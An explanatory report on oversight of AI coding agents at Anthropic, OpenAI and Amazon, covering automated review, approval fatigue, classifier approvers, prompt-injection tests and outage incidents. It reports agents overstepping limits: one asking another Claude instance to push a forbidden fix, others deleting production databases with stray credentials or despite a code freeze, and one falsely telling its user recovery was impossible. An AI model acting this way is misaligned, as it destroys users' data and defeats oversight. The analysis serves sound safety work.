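The team's rule for authors is "You land it, you own it". Whoever lands (merges) a change is responsible for it, even if every agent that reviewed it found no problems. The author has to stay around to watch the release and deal with anything that goes wrong.

The rule is harder to apply when Claude Tag does the merging. The owner is then presumably the person who asked for the change, who may have written two sentences in Slack and never opened the diff. That person can still explain why the change exists and decide to withdraw it. But repairing it requires understanding the code, and according to InfoQ, the team accepts that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. The owner will often ask Claude to explain and fix the fault. This should work for most faults, but an owner who depends on Claude will struggle most when it misdiagnoses the problem.

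Ownership matters more because the team is trying to involve fewer people. It wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person in the loop, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. If the author counts as that person, the team can reach this goal only by merging most changes without anyone else's approval. An agent's change that one colleague has read carefully would also count, though that is a much stronger review than an author approving work they requested.

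Wang says the team measures human time by tracking human approvals per pull request, human comments, and how long a pull request waits for a person. For approvals, it looks at the median and the 95th percentile. Once more than half of changes need no approval, the median is zero and can't fall further. The 95th percentile is then more useful because it shows whether the most heavily reviewed changes still get several approvals.

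The team can reduce human review only as long as revert and incident rates don't rise. If they do, Wang reasons, the team has only moved human effort from reviewing changes to repairing them. Including these rates makes for a better target than review time alone, which a team could cut to zero by approving everything. But the measures leave out the time an author spends directing agents and sorting through their findings, which may grow as colleagues review less. They also leave out shared understanding, which Wang names as the second job of code review.

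### Thirty thousand merges a day

Most of Anthropic's code is in one main repository, but Claude Code has its own. Anthropic (2026) reports that the main repository averaged about 2,500 merges a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September.

The comparison seems to set a September peak against an average for May. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Merges grew about sevenfold from the May average to the early September level, which is still very fast for four months. They fell below 1,000 a day in what the chart labels a quiet week at the end of July, which suggests that people were still starting most of the work.

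At this volume, people can't review every change. If each human review took ten minutes, which is too short for a large change but plenty for a small one, 30,000 reviews a day would take 5,000 hours, or the full working day of 625 people. At the prices Anthropic quoted to customers in March, machine review of that many changes would cost $450,000 to $750,000 a day, although the company's own costs are presumably lower.

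Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that testing also came under strain, with the number of automated test jobs growing 25-fold in six months. (CI, or continuous integration, means automatically testing every change as developers merge it.) Anthropic uses test impact analysis, which works out which tests a change could affect and runs only those. It patched the test selection service three times before finding a lasting solution. If the service leaves out a test that would have caught a fault, the fault can reach the merged code.

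A team in this position can also move slow tests to after the merge and run them once on a batch of, say, a hundred changes instead of once per change. If the run fails, the team can find a single faulty change in about seven further runs by repeatedly testing half of the remaining changes. Batching saves many test runs when most batches pass.

But by the time a late test finds a fault, the fault is already in the shared code, and other agents may have started building on it. Running tests late is therefore much safer when deployment waits for them and reverting is quick. A reviewer who approves a change before the slow tests have run also has less evidence than they would have had a year earlier. The Claude Code team runs its required checks before approval and again in the merge queue, which is more expensive.

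### A falling rate and a rising total

In the Claude Code repository, merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen.

Suppose, for illustration, that the repository had 1,000 merges in June and the team reverted 5% of them, or 50. September had twice as many merges and 60% of June's revert rate, so the team would have reverted 3% of 2,000 merges, or 60. The number of reverts would have risen by 20%, even though each change was much less likely to be reverted. The rise would be 20% whatever the June numbers were.

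The actual number of reverts could be higher or lower, because Anthropic gives both figures only as "more than". If merges grew to two and a half times their earlier number and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by half. If merges doubled and the rate halved, the number of reverts wouldn't have changed.

The revert rate is the right figure for deciding whether the process handles a typical change better than before, but users and on-call engineers are affected by the total. A limit on the rate alone lets the total grow as fast as the number of merges. If a repository's merges grew twelvefold, as Anthropic's headline figures for its main repository imply, and its revert rate held steady, its reverts would also grow twelvefold. The rate would have to fall by about 92% to keep the total level. Some growth in the total may be acceptable in exchange for more features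 and faster repairs, but a team can only judge that if it tracks the total too.

The way the team counts may also explain part of the fall in the revert rate. If developers split each change into two smaller ones and the same number of faults get through, merges double and the revert rate halves, even though the code is no better. Turning off a flag or repairing a fault with a second change may not count as a revert, and agents make such repairs easy. Recent changes have also had less time to fail. When Anthropic published the figures in mid-October, users had been running June's changes for about four months and some of September's for only two weeks.

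The models and review tools also changed during this period. Willison's list of public releases puts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in early June, Sonnet 5 at the end of that month, Opus 5 in late July, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Better models introduce fewer faults and find more of them, so the revert rate could have fallen even if the new approval policy had made things slightly worse. The figures are good evidence that the whole arrangement didn't raise the revert rate, but they don't measure how many of the remaining faults a human reviewer would have caught.

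Clinton describes a more direct test of the AI reviewers, using the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. The automated process would have caught about a third of them. This result is meaningful because whatever checks were in place at the time had missed all of those bugs. But the test leaves out the bugs that human reviewers caught, some of which the AI reviewers might have missed.

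Such tests can also become too easy. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the score. This is good practice and few teams do it, but if a team keeps adjusting a reviewer to the same cases, the score will eventually overstate how well the reviewer handles new ones. The company's review agents can also look up past incidents while they work, which would inflate the score if the lookup included the incidents in the test.

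People already check a sample of the automated approvals. If they recorded how often they would have blocked a change, Anthropic could estimate how many changes are merged that a human reviewer would have stopped. Checking one merge in a hundred at the September peak would mean about 300 reviews a day, or 50 hours of work at ten minutes each, which a company of Anthropic's size could staff.

Publishing the results would help outsiders, who have extra reason to be cautious because Anthropic sells the reviewer whose success it is reporting and chose which figures to release. But its engineers know the system better than anyone else, and some of what they disclosed, such as the fifty rounds of review, is not flattering.

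### When every reviewer is Claude

Stacking layers works best when they fail on different changes. Suppose two reviewers each miss one serious fault in five. If their misses are unrelated, one fault in 25 gets past both, but if they always miss the same faults, one in five still gets through.

Clinton argues that Anthropic's review agents don't share biases and blind spots, because each has a narrow task and its own context. This probably helps, since an agent that looks only for security faults doesn't have to divide its attention between security and naming. But separate instructions can't supply knowledge that the underlying model lacks, and paddo objects that every reviewer in the October account is Claude.

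paddo has some data on this. Over five weeks, models from other companies reviewed 51 changes or versions of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and in 29 cases they found at least one serious bug. Among the bugs were a refund counted twice after a payment timed out and a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong, and Claude discarded those after checking them against the code.

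The numbers are rough, as paddo says. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, some commits arrived between the two reviews, and Claude was running at medium effort. The most important omission is a comparison with a second Claude review, since any second review might find something the first missed. But in paddo's separate coding tests, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while a Gemini model passed them every time. This supports the idea that rerunning one model tends to reproduce its mistakes. Adding another company's model as a reviewer costs much less than adding a person, and is worth trying even on this evidence.

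A person can also notice problems that have nothing to do with the quality of the code. An Anthropic agent that investigates incidents may read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it may not deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude instance over Slack on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt.

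The problem was that an agent had got around the limits on its own permissions by asking another agent to act for it. The fix itself may have been good, so a reviewer that reads only the diff could miss the problem, as could a classifier that judges risk from the content of a change. Clinton concluded that companies should restrict what agents can access and do, including which other agents they can reach, because instructions to a model don't reliably constrain it.

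### Claude Ship

In November, Anthropic began offering much of this arrangement to customers as Claude Ship. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes its three agents. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward, still in beta, works on failed tests, merge conflicts and reviewers' comments. Claude Approvals, also in beta, applies a team's rules about who has to approve what.

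According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, a team writes those rules in a policy file stored with its code. The file sets how many people must approve each kind of change, which code always needs a person's approval, and whether the author counts as an approver. Within those rules, Claude can approve routine changes itself, a decision the company still reserved for people in March. The policy file deserves the same protection as billing code, because an agent that could edit it without review could loosen the rules for its own later changes. As a similar precaution, Anthropic's command for letting a single developer try the service won't commit pending edits to files that set rules for agents or control the project's automation, so the developer has to commit them by hand.

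Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that Anthropic warns Claude Ship may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". Anthropic advises teams to start Claude Approvals in observe mode, in which the agent posts its decisions but approves nothing, and to enforce those decisions once they match those of the team's reviewers. But overall agreement is a weak test, because if people approve 95% of pull requests, an agent that approves everything will agree with them 95% of the time. A team would learn more by checking whether the agent also held back the changes that people refused.

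## OpenAI and Anthropic: approving an agent's actions on live systems

Meta's RADAR and the Claude Code team's classifier both evaluate a change after an agent has written it. When an agent acts directly on a live system, for instance by deleting a database or restructuring a table, approval has to come before the command runs, because there may be no pull request or staged release, and no way to undo the command.

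Coding agents have usually asked for approval through a permission prompt, which shows the user the action an agent proposes and waits for a yes or no. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user gets a prompt before the agent runs commands or modifies files. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a confined environment in which it can read files, edit chosen folders and run local commands without asking. It needs approval for anything outside the sandbox, which is often a routine action such as fetching a web page.

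Approval prompts are a very good safeguard when the user reads and understands every one. But an agent that works for hours can produce hundreds of them, and few people keep reading as carefully as they did at the start.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews.

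Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever they answered. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the loss of attention from approving many requests in a row. Real users refuse 3% of all prompts, and refusing that share at random would stop 3% of the dangerous ones, so testers late in a long session did little better than chance.

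The testers had less to lose than people working on their own systems, who might check a command more carefully if it named their own database. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But neither point easily explains the decline within sessions, and a smaller experiment from elsewhere is consistent with the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent overstepped its task, a person had usually explicitly approved the action. Policies participants wrote in advance blocked even less of the overreach than approving actions one at a time did.

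Tedium also leads people to remove the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed altogether. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports from Anthropic's earlier research that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users have learned how the agent behaves on their kind of work, but several hundred harmless sessions are weak evidence about a disaster that might happen once in ten thousand sessions.

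*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few cases evidently involved both. A prompt to run a script by name looks routine whatever the script contains, so even an attentive user may be unable to tell what it will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in production tools are just a raw command on a single line.

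Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that prompts state whether the user could reverse an action, and that tools stop treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. For a deletion, a good prompt might read "this removes the live customer database, whose last separate backup is three months old". Few people would approve that without thinking, but the tool can display the warning only if it has access to those facts.

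People do reject an agent's requests when it asks less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. This suggests that the same users will read a request that seems worth reading, though the figure doesn't measure safety, since many of those rejections must be about taste or scope.

### A second model as the approver

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that it sends approval requests a user would have answered to a separate Codex agent. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the sandbox stays the same. The main agent's job is to finish the task, which gives it a reason to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one proposed action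 should run, given what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage.

Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier in the same role. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier also interprets consent narrowly. For example, a request to clean up old branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

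| | Auto-review (OpenAI) | Auto mode (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a check | Actions inside the sandbox | Reading and searching files, edits inside the project, and actions under narrow rules the user has set |
| Goes to the second model | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Everything else, including most shell commands |
| Brings in a person | Codex finds no safer route | Claude asks for a go-ahead, or the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session |
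| User's power to overrule a denial | One retry of that exact action, which the reviewer can deny again | Explicit consent for most actions; for a few categories, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally |

The retry rule in OpenAI's *Auto-review* puts the company's policy above the user's decision in some cases. This protects an employer from an employee who would override a refusal out of frustration, but it also means that the person responsible for a system may not make the final decision on an action, at least while using that mode.

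Auto-review does not check actions inside the sandbox, so the most important decision is how to configure the sandbox. If the sandbox has a network connection and credentials for a live database, a destructive command could run without being reviewed. Auto mode checks shell commands one at a time and relies less on a boundary, but it has to evaluate many more actions.

OpenAI illustrates the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

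At ten seconds each, 720 prompts would take two hours. A user who gets only three can spend ten minutes on each and still save an hour and a half. But the reviewer has already stopped the actions behind those three prompts, and the user never sees the 713 it approved, where a mistake would do damage.

The illustration doesn't include the number of dangerous actions that Auto-review approved, but OpenAI's tests allow a rough estimate. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent did something harmful while trying too hard to finish its task. If it denied the same share of dangerous actions among the 720 requests, and all seven denials were justified, then about one of the 713 actions it approved was dangerous. The expected number is lower if some of the denials were false alarms, and higher if real cases are harder to recognise than synthetic ones.

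### How often the second model is wrong

An approver can block harmless actions or let dangerous ones through, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. In Anthropic's first published tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action.

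That kind of mistake will be hard to eliminate, because people give instructions loosely and often don't know how far their consent extends. A colleague would ask, and auto mode can also prompt the user, but doing so whenever consent was slightly unclear would bring back the prompts it was meant to replace.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved. It missed 116, and testers stopped only 6 of those. Having a tired person review the commands that auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

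Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor things, auto mode's share of serious harm would be lower even if it were no safer.

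Both companies also tested attacks in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models, since attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no approver. Auto-review still greatly reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 19.03% without it. OpenAI released a newer version before Anthropic published the results.

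OpenAI warns that Auto-review offers no guarantees and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary. Trębacz and colleagues want other forms of monitoring for that risk.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions started by other programs or configured for US health-privacy law still begin in manual mode. Anthropic continues to recommend that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

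That advice makes sense if such reviews are rare, even though the company's own study found that people miss most dangerous commands. The testers were clicking through a long series of prompts, unlike an engineer who reviews an action on the live database twice a week. An organisation can arrange this with auto mode's strictest rules, which prevent the classifier from ever approving certain actions. It can use them to leave the deletion of production data to a person.

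### Three deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted the database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's business community, he had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then falsely told him that recovery was impossible, but he got the data back. The records were real, but Lemkin called the app a demo, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

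A clear prompt before the deletion would probably have prevented it, because Lemkin had typed eleven warnings against any change and had every reason to refuse. The freeze was only text in a conversation, and no software enforced it. Narrower permissions would have been even more reliable than a prompt. Replit then used one database for both development and live data, so an experimenting agent could reach live data as well. Within days the company began separating the two, and today it gives each published app its own production database. A backup limited the harm, though the agent's false statement nearly kept Lemkin from using it.

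In February 2026, the online course platform DataTalks.Club lost its whole production system. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He had asked Claude Code to remove duplicate resources that the agent had mistakenly created with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. Without his noticing, the agent had replaced the current file with an older one that listed the live platform. It then said it would run Terraform's destroy command because that would be cleaner than deleting the resources one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it proceed.

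He had in effect received an approval prompt and approved the command. A second prompt would have changed nothing. A list of what the command would destroy might have prevented the loss, since it would have included the production database. Keeping the new project's infrastructure separate from the old one's would have prevented it. Claude had advised him to do this, but he declined, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The automatic backups disappeared with the database, and AWS took 24 hours to restore a copy that he couldn't see in his own account. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, tests every day that he can restore one, and runs every destructive command himself.

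In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, from Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation. Deleting the volume, which held the production database, also removed the backups Crane could see, leaving him with one from three months earlier. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were.

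Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons is poor evidence of what caused an action. But if this account is accurate, a confirmation prompt written by the agent would have wrongly told the user that a staging volume was about to be deleted. Railway's system was better placed to prompt the user, because it could have checked whether a live service was using the volume. Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent to a phone.

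Narrower permissions might also have stopped the agent, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether they were available. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. He says every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the option wasn't obvious when creating one. These limits control where a token works but not what it can do there. Web domains usually belong to live services, so a token limited to the live environment might have managed the domains and still been able to delete the database.

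A recent backup stored elsewhere would have reduced a lost weekend to a few hours' interruption, though it wouldn't have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data, and that it keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Deletions made through Railway's website already had a 48-hour recovery period, which the company has now extended to deletions requested by software. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explains to that customer that the recovery period covered only deletions made through the website.

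All three owners eventually recovered their data in ways they hadn't known were possible, but others may not be able to. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes months of editing lost after an agent got access to a production server. Delaying permanent deletion takes the least effort of the remedies, and it works even when the user, the agent and the approver all make the same mistake, as long as someone notices before the delay ends.

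### Agents as first responders to outages

None of those three agents was dealing with an emergency. If an agent has to wait for a person during an outage, the service stays down while an engineer wakes up, finds a laptop and works out what is happening.

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond first to production problems. Companies set their alarms to go off rarely because each one may wake an engineer, so they ignore many weak signs of problems that later become outages. An agent can examine thousands of these signs at little cost. In Tane's design, it investigates each problem, fixes what it can through automation or a pull request, and calls a person only when it is stuck, handing over the evidence it has gathered. Tane is building a company, polylane, on this idea.

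Hochstein (2026), who writes about failures in complex systems, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to resolve many outages, which requires permission to act on live systems without asking. But Hochstein also expects that one day they'll meet a problem too complex for them and make it worse while trying to fix it. Engineers will join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, possibly while the agents are still acting. Hochstein doesn't expect better models to solve this, because more capable agents may behave in ways that are harder for people to predict.

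They disagree mainly about whether an agent can recognize when it needs help. Tane's plan depends on the agent asking for help at the right moment, but the PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem with a deletion when it could have asked. That was one agent in a tool with poor safeguards, so the incident shows that this failure is possible but not that it is common. Hochstein's warning is a forecast that also gives no frequency.

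The balance also depends on what the agents can break. Suppose they shorten 200 small outages a year by 20 minutes each, saving about 67 hours. Prolonging one incident by ten hours wouldn't cancel that gain, but destroying the only copy of customers' data could. The case for letting agents act alone therefore weakens as actions become harder to undo. It is stronger for easily reversed steps such as returning to the previous version, which AWS's release pipeline already does without waiting for an engineer.

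A more cautious arrangement keeps much of the speed. In *AI First Responder*, lexler gives the agent read-only access to production, so that it has a diagnosis and perhaps a draft fix ready when the engineer joins. A person must then approve any change, sometimes by pressing a single button. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes using Claude to investigate failures in the company's own build and deployment systems, guided by a running log of earlier incidents. However, read-only access has to be enforced on every route the agent could use to make a change, as Anthropic found when its incident agent asked another Claude instance to push a fix.

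The single button is also a permission prompt, and an engineer woken at three in the morning may press it as readily as Anthropic's testers approved theirs. But the request comes with evidence, and such requests are far less frequent than a coding agent's. For severe outages, a team could call an engineer when the agent begins its first repair instead of when it gives up, and halt the agent after a set number of failed attempts. That would address Hochstein's fear that people will arrive too late, but it would also wake them for some problems the agent would have solved.

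Tane suggests that teams start by giving an agent read access and one noisy alarm, then count how often over two weeks an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent didn't. This is an easy and sensible way to test how well an agent diagnoses common faults. But two weeks of a noisy alarm will almost never include the kind of incident Hochstein has in mind, so a team that wants to let its agents make repairs would also need to stage complicated failures in a test environment and see when the agents ask for help.

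## Amazon: outages and a senior engineer's signature

In December 2025, an AI agent at Amazon reportedly deleted part of a live system using an engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve the deletion. In March 2026, after a week of failures on Amazon's shopping site, a senior vice president reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any change they made with AI help. Amazon says a permissions mistake caused the December incident, only one of the March failures involved AI, and it introduced no such rule.

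Amazon's shop and AWS had separate failures, months apart and with different causes, but later accounts often merge them. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, attributes outages at both businesses to AI-assisted code.

### The December deletion

AWS Cost Explorer lets customers see what they spend on Amazon's cloud services. In mid-December it was down for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the servers and settings that software runs on. Rebuilding one is a common way to repair a test system, but customers of a live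 system have no service until the rebuild finishes.

Amazon responded with a post that GeekWire called unusually pointed. Amazon confirmed that Cost Explorer had failed in one of its 39 regions, which The Decoder reported was one of two in mainland China. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to a user or program). It called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and said no customer had contacted it about the problem. It did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment, but that detail and the 13-hour figure still come only from unnamed sources.

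Three employees also told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its post, it then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier failure was in an internal system, but too little is public to judge what Q did.

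### How one person's approval became enough

Engineers at AWS normally need a second person's approval for changes like these. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers in both cases didn't need the second approval. Amazon said the engineer in December had "broader permissions than expected".

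Together, these accounts suggest that the deletion went through because of how the engineer's role was configured. When a command arrives, the system checks whether the role behind it may carry out the action. A correctly configured role would have refused the deletion or made it wait for a colleague's approval. Kiro was using this engineer's role, which apparently did neither, so the system treated Kiro's command as if the engineer had typed it.

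By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. But the operator who started it answers the prompt, so even if they read it carefully, only one person has approved the action. Public accounts don't establish whether the engineer approved this deletion or had turned the prompts off. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which is consistent with both possibilities.

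Amazon argued that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", because a person or any other tool with the same role could have made the same mistake. AWS's history supports the claim that a person could have made such a mistake. In 2017, an employee who meant to remove a few servers entered a command incorrectly and removed far more, causing a major outage, according to Axios' *Amazon blames human error for Tuesday's massive AWS outage* (2017).

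A person with the same role could also have chosen to delete the environment, as Kiro did, but most engineers would hesitate to delete a live service to fix a fault in it. In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, described an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and becomes fixated on deleting and recreating it. He was speaking generally, in an interview covered in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. If agents are prone to this, Kiro's involvement was probably more than a coincidence.

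Amazon is still right to put permissions first, because it can correct a role's permissions more reliably than an agent's judgement. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) also treats access as the main problem. Amazon's remedies included staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, whether or not the engineer uses AI.

### A week of failures in March

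Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Detailed accounts exist for only two of them, based mostly on internal documents that Business Insider obtained.

On 2 March, shoppers saw incorrect delivery times. NDTV, relaying the documents, reports about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and says that Amazon Q was partly responsible. On 5 March, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours. The documents put the loss at 6.3 million orders and attribute it to a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. OpenClawAI, a weaker second-hand source, quotes a passage saying that a single authorised operator could make a configuration change capable of causing widespread failures, with no automated check beforehand.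 If the quotation is accurate, this outage resembles Cloudflare's, in which configuration changes weren't subject to the precautions that applied to software.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, devoted a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the failures. A briefing note for the meeting referred to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note also listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were not yet fully established, as a contributing factor. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, CNBC reported. They may have been correcting a mistake or trying to avoid embarrassment, but there is no public evidence to show which.

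Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the error spread further than they should have.

Amazon's reply leaves much of the briefing note unanswered. This change was AI-assisted even though it contained no AI-written code. Amazon also says that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with an engineer acting on an AI tool's bad advice, although the old wiki page might have misled a person too. Amazon's count covers a single week, whereas the note described a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025.

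However, Amazon is probably right about the largest outage. It doesn't say which incident involved AI, but the documents connect Q to the one on 2 March. If no other incident involved AI, then AI had no part in the six-hour outage on 5 March, which accounts for about 98% of the orders reported lost on those two days. Headlines that blamed the site's collapse on an AI agent's advice would then have combined the cause of the 2 March incident with the damage from the 5 March outage.

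### The disputed rule

The Financial Times attributes the sign-off requirement to Treadwell's briefing note, which its reporters saw. The requirement would have applied to any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer. Amazon told Fortune that these engineers do not need senior sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In a public statement, Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It adds that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

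Treadwell may have proposed a rule that the company then dropped or narrowed, or the note may have been loosely worded. There is fairly good evidence that the note contained such a sentence, but little that the rule ever took effect. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the extra reviews as established fact but offers no separate evidence for them.

Reports give more detail about a broader measure. According to the documents, Amazon would spend 90 days adding what Treadwell called "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers. Engineers would have to record each change in an internal approval tool, pass automated reliability checks, and have two people review their work. OpenClawAI adds that directors and vice presidents had to audit production changes in their organisations.

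Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes this reset and also reports a company spokesperson's denial that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. The two are consistent because the reset covers particular systems and applies to everyone who works on them. Amazon could therefore require more approvals on its most important systems without having a special rule for AI.

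### What a senior engineer would have caught

A second reader would probably have stopped the December deletion. A request to delete a live service's environment is alarming if it says plainly what will be deleted, and such requests should be rare enough that people still read them. The reader wouldn't have needed to be senior, because any colleague who knew that customers were using the system could have objected. The peer review Amazon introduced therefore fits this failure better than a rule based on rank. The sign-off rule also wouldn't have applied if the engineer was senior, and the public accounts don't give the engineer's rank.

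Experience would have mattered more on 2 March. Someone who had worked on the system for years might have known that the wiki was out of date, or noticed that the change didn't match how the system now worked. But reviewers usually see only the change, not the advice behind it. If the engineer made the edit by hand after asking an AI tool a question, nothing in the code would have shown that AI was involved, and the rule would have applied only if the engineer mentioned it.

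The rule would probably have made no difference on 5 March. AI apparently wasn't involved, the operator was authorised to make the change, and the change skipped an approval process that already existed. Requiring another signature doesn't help if people can deploy without it, so software has to block the change until all the approvals are in place. In its extract from the documents, Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorisation, data corruption and weak safeguards in the control plane (the software that manages other systems) among the causes of the wider trend. Enforcing approvals in software would address bypassed authorisation for every engineer, with or without AI.

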